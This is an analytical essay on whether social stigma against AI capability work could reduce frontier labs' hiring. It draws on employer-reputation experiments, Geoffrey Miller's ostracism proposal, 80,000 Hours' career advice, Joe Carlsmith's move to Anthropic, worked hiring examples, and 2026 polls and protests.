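Some job seekers care more than others about an employer's moral reputation. In 2023, Colonnelli and colleagues reported a field experiment with Brazil's largest job platform that varied what people learned about employers' environmental, social and governance practices. On average, job seekers preferred employers with better practices, and the preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. A company's reputation can therefore matter much more if it hires graduates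 than if it hires warehouse staff.

A good reputation can also make employees behave worse. List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 people online for a short transcription task that gave them chances to cheat, and told some of them about the employer's good works. According to a summary by Hedblom and colleagues, this led some employees to misbehave more. One explanation is moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do something bad. The reverse may have happened in Zurich, where people in the immoral job were more willing to pay for a small good deed.

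### Complaints about recruitment

Employers in unpopular industries often say they struggle to hire. Schneider and colleagues note that tobacco companies have warned shareholders about this. They also cite a 2019 CNBC report on hiring at Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data. Former recruiters told CNBC that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85 per cent to between 35 and 55 per cent. Facebook said the figures were wrong. Its workforce grew by 36 per cent in the year to March 2019, so even if the recruiters were right, the company kept expanding.

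Enrolment in American petroleum engineering degrees fell by about three-quarters after 2014, according to a count by Lloyd Heinze, a professor at Texas Tech University. The price of oil also fell, from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and companies laid off engineers in large numbers. Enrolment had collapsed after an earlier fall in the price in the 1980s, when few students had heard of climate change. The industry's reputation on climate may have kept students away after prices recovered, but we can't tell how many from total enrolment.

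Wages give somewhat better evidence. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2020) found that companies and sectors with better environmental records pay less, even for the same occupation and after adjusting for differences between workers. This is consistent with polluting employers having to pay more because people dislike working for them. They could also pay more because their work is dirtier, more dangerous or farther from a city, and some of those differences are hard to measure.

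The evidence is even weaker for weapons makers. British defence companies have complained that protests keep them away from university careers fairs. The protests show that some students object strongly, but those students might never have applied anyway. A better test would be to send graduates job offers that differ only in whether the employer makes missiles or medical scanners, and compare how many reply to each. No known experiment has done this with a weapons or oil company.

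### How large a shift to expect

The measured effects are large enough to matter to employers but far too small to put them out of business. A good reputation raised applications by about 25 per cent and lowered the pay people asked for by roughly 10 to 40 per cent. Actual pay is around 7 to 15 per cent higher in industries with bad reputations, and 24 per cent higher for American executives, but nobody has shown how much of this difference is caused by reputation.

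Suppose a bad reputation hurts recruitment as much as the good one helped it, so that one applicant in five drops out. A company with 100 applicants for three posts still has 80. If it can't tell them apart, or doesn't need to, the loss will hardly matter. But if it wants the three best people, and each of them has the same one-in-five chance of dropping out, it has a 49 per cent chance of losing at least one of them. The harm depends on how much better the third-best applicant is than the fourth.

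## Social pressure against taking capability jobs

The employers in those studies had somewhat better or worse reputations than others. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described a much harsher stigma in his entry to a 2023 essay contest about how soon artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) might arrive. He argued that the public could come to see AI research as evil, and that researchers would then struggle to find a partner, keep their friends or rent a flat. He thought most would rather move to gaming or cybersecurity, where they could still earn well without strangers despising them.

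Miller expected job losses, pornographic deepfakes and attacks with hacked drones to set off this backlash. In the essay he took no position on whether it would be good, but by 2025 he was calling for it. He urged people who fear AI to stigmatise and ostracise everyone working in the industry, including safety staff at the frontier laboratories, and later to offer them a way back if they blew the whistle on their employers.

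His case depends on four claims:

1. Capability work does serious harm.
2. Researchers care enough about their standing to give up a good job.
3. Enough of them would refuse.
4. Their refusal would slow the work down.

### Whether the work is harmful

One opponent of frontier AI laboratories advises every software engineer who asks about joining one against it. The opponent argues that these laboratories mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them knows how to control such machines. In the opponent's view, working on safety there is no excuse, because most of that work helps the company build its next model or justify building it.

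The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was much less sure, and in 2023 it reviewed jobs at leading laboratories and gave its overall recommendation as "it's complicated". It thought that speeding up AI capabilities was probably harmful, because that leaves the world less time to prepare. But it also thought some capability work could help. Faster progress by careful companies might keep careless ones out of the field, and a delay now might lead to a sudden jump later, once more computing power was available. It put the question to 22 well-informed people, and the 11 who answered disagreed with one another.

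80,000 Hours advised readers to judge the role as well as the company. It told them to avoid work that made training very large models more efficient unless they felt very good about the laboratory, and to be similarly wary of marketing and fundraising. It was more enthusiastic about safety research and information security. It suggested keeping 6 to 12 months' living costs in savings so that they could afford to quit. A reader objected that this was like advising people on jobs at the Manhattan Project after a physicist had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 10 per cent. 80,000 Hours replied that AI was different because a careful project might greatly reduce the danger.

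Someone can agree with Miller about the danger and still take a job at an AI company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explains why he did so in late 2025, after almost seven years at a large funder of AI safety work. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence yet.

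Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help decide what character and values Claude should have, which he thought he could do better there than anywhere else. He believes, with less confidence than he would like, that the company does more good than harm. A leading developer can share credible evidence of danger or support regulation in ways that outsiders can't. But Carlsmith would not rule out working for a harmful company if his own work there did good.

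If Carlsmith is right, stigma against everyone at a laboratory would also drive away people who make it safer. Miller replies that safety staff make the company look responsible and so help it carry on. Both could be right about different people, which is a reason to judge roles separately, as 80,000 Hours did.

Disagreement about whether capability work is harmful also limits the effect of shaming. Engineers in Field's survey mostly thought the catastrophic risks were overstated. Someone who believes her work will cure diseases is more likely to feel misjudged than ashamed.

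### Whose disapproval counts

Miller thinks AI researchers are easy to shame because they are used to money and admiration. He contrasts them with people who study intelligence or behaviour genetics, who have faced hostility for decades and become less sensitive to it. But those fields still exist, and the hostility has left them with people who mind it less, much as people with fewer scruples took the immoral job in the Zurich experiment.

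80,000 Hours advised people who are unusually sensitive to social pressure not to work at an AI lab, because they might absorb their colleagues' views. If those people follow the advice, outsiders will find it harder to shame the people who do take the jobs.

A researcher may also care a lot about some people's opinions and very little about everyone else's. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee guessed that social surroundings distort people's judgement far more than owning company shares does. He thought that even choosing between Berkeley and San Francisco had perhaps ten times the effect of owning shares. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a researcher whose friends all work at laboratories could easily ignore the general public.

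Friends who worry about AI are best placed to talk someone out of a capabilities job, but many of them don't want to lose the friendship. Miller complains that they still see AI lab staff as part of their own tribe. One supporter of stigma, who had protested outside AI companies, asked Miller for a guide to holding a firm moral line without wrecking all his friendships.

In 2023 an effective altruist publicly pleaded with others in the movement not to criticise those who "sell out" to OpenAI or Anthropic. Some restraint is reasonable, since outsiders rarely know what else a person was offered or what they hope to do inside the company. But a candidate who is still deciding needs to hear the arguments against the job, and if criticism were off limits, they would hear mostly from the company's recruiters.

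Other readers of Miller's essay doubted that ordinary disapproval would be enough. One thought it would take a taboo as strong as the one against incest, pointing out that pornography is a huge industry that employs plenty of skilled people despite its bad name. Miller replied that a pornographic film needs only a small crew and a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment, while an AI company needs investors, expensive computers and offices, and could lose all of them to stigma.

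Investors showed little disgust at Anthropic in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, and that they had risen by more than a quarter by the end of the month. With that much money, the company can also afford to pay reluctant recruits extra. Disreputable industries seem to pay 7 to 15 per cent more than others, a small premium compared with the stock that AI laboratories already offer.

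### What happens when people refuse

Suppose 1,000 qualified people want to work at a laboratory that has 500 capability jobs. Of these people, 300 are scrupulous, meaning that moral disapproval might make them turn the job down. If nobody withdraws and the laboratory hires at random, it hires about 150 scrupulous people.

Now suppose half of the scrupulous candidates withdraw. The company still has 850 candidates, including 150 scrupulous ones, so it fills all 500 posts. But the expected number of scrupulous staff falls to

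500 × 150 / 850,

or about 88.

| | Nobody withdraws | Half the scrupulous withdraw | All the scrupulous withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates left | 1,000 | 850 | 700 |
| Posts filled | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Scrupulous staff | 150 | 88 | 0 |
| Lowest-ranked person hired, if the company takes the best | 500th | 588th | 714th |

More than half of the candidates would have to withdraw before any post went unfilled. The pool has only 300 scrupulous people, so that can't happen unless the stigma also deters people who see little wrong with the work.

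The last row assumes that scrupulous people are as able as everyone else. If half of the scrupulous people withdraw, the company loses 75 of its best 500 candidates and replaces them with people ranked between 501st and 588th. If each replacement does 95 per cent as much work as the person they replace, the company loses the work of fewer than four people out of 500.

Refusal slows the work when the people who refuse have rare skills. Suppose only 20 of the candidates know how to keep a very large training run from failing, and the company needs all of them. If six are scrupulous and three of those refuse, three jobs stay empty until the company can train replacements, and the whole project may have to wait. These three refusals could delay the work more than 150 did in the larger pool. Meta's 2025 offers suggest that employers believe some researchers are this hard to replace.

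A campaign against taking capability jobs could achieve a lot by persuading a few leading researchers, but may achieve very little by deterring students or ordinary engineers. Leading researchers also have the most to lose by refusing these jobs.

People who join an AI lab often say that someone less careful would otherwise get the job. One critic, who always advises against joining, thinks this argument requires a lot of one person, who must be no better at capability work than the next engineer, much better at making the company safer, and unable to do more good elsewhere. The critic would also rather not be in a position where humanity's future depends on not being too good at one's job. In the example, the company fills the post either way, which supports part of the usual excuse but doesn't show that a careful engineer makes the company any safer.

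Refusing can do good even if it doesn't slow the company. Of the 150 people who withdrew, about 75 would have got a job. If they all went into safety work instead, they would add nearly 7 per cent to the 1,100 people in the 2025 tally. Fewer would actually move, because the field already turns away most applicants and lacks senior people to supervise them. But people who could pass a frontier laboratory's interviews would probably need less supervision than most applicants.

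Some people would refuse a capabilities job whatever the consequences, because they think it is wrong to take part in dangerous work. The argument that someone else would take the job anyway doesn't address their objection. 80,000 Hours was unsure whether it is permissible to take a job that causes serious harm but does more good overall.

### Losing the people who object

The fall from 150 scrupulous employees to 88 could matter more than the unchanged headcount. Suppose executives would give in to a petition if at least 100 employees threatened to leave, and only scrupulous employees would make that threat. The petition could then succeed at the company with 150 but not at the one with 88.

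80,000 Hours thought that a good employee could become part of a company's "conscience" and complain, blow the whistle or resign if she saw something seriously harmful. The opponent of laboratory jobs doubts that a new recruit would get the chance. Companies show their most sensitive work to senior staff, and an employee can usually blow the whistle only once. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so she might keep waiting for better evidence until it was too late.

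Coxon's resignation counts against the strongest form of this argument. He had held his job long enough to be believed, and millions of people read his warning. Someone who quietly turned down the same job would not have made the news. But few employees are willing to do what he did, so losing an average scrupulous recruit probably matters less than his example suggests.

Carlsmith worries that Anthropic is already taking too much of the safety community's talent, and accepts that he is adding to the problem. If everyone works at the same company, they may start to think alike and become reluctant to criticise it, and one bad decision there would do more damage. Some pressure against joining Anthropic could therefore help the safety field by persuading people to work for governments, non-profits or other companies, even if it did nothing to slow AI.

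Stigma also makes hiring harder for companies that attract conscientious people than for their less careful rivals. Suppose 60 per cent of one company's candidates are conscientious, compared with 10 per cent of its rival's. If half of the conscientious candidates withdraw from each, the first company loses 30 per cent of its candidates and the second loses 5 per cent.

The same could happen between countries. In survey results published by Stanford University's AI Index in 2025, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Disapproval of AI in California is unlikely to make a researcher in Beijing resign. Carlsmith notes, in a different context, that some developers say they would carry on whatever anyone else did.

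Miller hopes the stigma would spread worldwide and make a treaty possible, as horror at the gas attacks of the First World War helped bring about a ban on chemical weapons. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because Miller wants to stop AI from being developed, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their manufacture. Several countries kept stockpiling them for decades.

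### Criticising a job and harassing a person

Criticizing someone's job is different from harassing her. Criticism includes telling a friend that her work endangers people, refusing to recommend her employer, or protesting outside its office. She can respond to it, and she can end it by leaving the job. Harassment targets her personally, through threats, calls to her relatives or a crowd outside her home, and may well continue after she resigns.

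Miller opposes violence, partly because he thinks violent movements lose their moral advantage. But some of what he predicted, such as nurseries and schools turning away researchers' children, would punish people who had done nothing wrong.

One person who shared Miller's view of the laboratories objected to calling their researchers evil. This person thought it was fine to tell a researcher that her work was evil, or that it might kill everyone, but that calling her evil would close off conversation and make it harder for her to change her mind gradually. Miller replied that a decade of polite conversation had failed to slow the companies down. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that insults would have worked better.

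People in this exchange had brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. An alignment researcher at OpenAI who had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust read it and called the comparison abhorrent. He said it did not make him want to talk to the people who used it, and he doubted that the tactic would work. His reaction is weak evidence about whether the tactic works, since someone who did feel ashamed might say the same. But safety groups outside AI companies need help from people like him. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on OpenAI employees, who might not have helped people who shunned them.

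Threats do further damage. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said he was no longer a member and that it was committed to non-violence. A company can use such an incident as a reason to treat all its critics as dangerous, and employees who feel unsafe have good reason to side with their employer.

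### Pressure on hiring by late 2026

TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 per cent of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52 per cent for arms manufacturers. Social media companies did worse than AI companies, and tobacco and gambling companies did worst.

The people the laboratories want to hire may view AI companies more favourably than others do. In the same survey, 76 per cent of people who never used AI disliked AI companies, but among daily users 41 per cent had a favourable view and 34 per cent an unfavourable one. Most engineers who could work at a laboratory probably use AI every day.

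American surveys mostly ask about AI in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five of them, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Views were almost evenly split in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), with 46 per cent favourable and 45 per cent unfavourable in early October. A month earlier the same pollster had found 42 per cent favourable and 51 per cent unfavourable, so opinion seems to have improved during a period of alarming news.

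Age may matter more for recruitment. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, rising to 65 per cent of those under 30. Most of the laboratories' future applicants will be young. But half of all respondents also said AI was good for them personally, and people who think AI is bad for society may still take a job at an AI company because the job would be very good for them.

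None of these figures measures stigma against employees, because people can dislike AI companies and still be proud of a daughter who works for one. A pollster could ask people whether they would be proud of a daughter who took such a job, or whether they would think less of a friend who did.

Protests became common in 2026. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) covers a July march by hundreds of people from OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes an October rally, part of a nationwide protest. Katsuyama's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026) reports that AI researchers were among the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading.

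Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports that one man, Elliot Callender, stopped eating to protest the company's use of AI to improve AI. He wanted Anthropic to end the practice, lobby for a treaty and warn users about its product. The October protesters wanted a freeze on rapid development and more regulation from Congress. Companies and politicians could meet these demands without anyone turning down a job. But employees have to walk past the protesters, which may make some of them think about their work in a way that an opinion poll doesn't.

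Wiblin thinks companies fear looking like the bad guys to their own staff, and says they also fear that this would make hiring harder. His claim is plausible, but he gives no hiring figures to support it. It is also a claim about what executives fear, and fear could change their behaviour before they lost any recruits.

The most specific account of candidates turning jobs down for moral reasons comes from Amodei, who describes recruits telling rival companies why they chose Anthropic. Fore quotes him saying in 2024 that after five such explanations, "the other company gets really sick of it" and soon sets up a similar team. Amodei doesn't say how many candidates did this, and he has an obvious interest in telling a story that favors his company.

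Even if he is right, these people turned down one frontier laboratory to join another, so the number of people doing capability work didn't fall. They also gave up very little, because Anthropic pays as well as its rivals. This kind of pressure may improve how a company behaves because researchers can apply it without leaving the industry. Miller wants them to leave, which is a much larger sacrifice.

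Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* ("AI company staff complain of stress caused by psychological pressure") relays a Financial Times report that many researchers are resigning because of moral fatigue, psychological strain or doubts about the safety of their work. Several employees of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, had gone on sick leave with stress. Their absence leaves fewer people to notice when a new model is dangerous, and it doesn't slow capability work.

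There is no public evidence that hiring has suffered. No laboratory has published how many candidates refuse its offers or how many applications it receives from the people it most wants. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, which would have been difficult if many qualified people had stayed away.

However, growth can hide refusals. A company that wants to hire 600 people has to make 750 offers if 80 per cent of candidates accept, and 1,000 if only 60 per cent do. It ends up with the same number of employees either way, so an outsider who counts them won't see that one candidate in five has changed their mind. The September headcount also came too early to show the effect of that month's resignations and warnings.

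The companies could measure the effect from their own records by comparing the share of offers candidates refused before and after September 2026. They could also check whether it rose most among senior researchers, whose refusals would slow the work most. If Amodei's recruits do as he asks, his rivals also have written explanations from some of the candidates who turned them down. People who never applied are harder to study because they leave no record. A university could find some of them by asking its machine-learning graduates each year which employers they had ruled out, and why.
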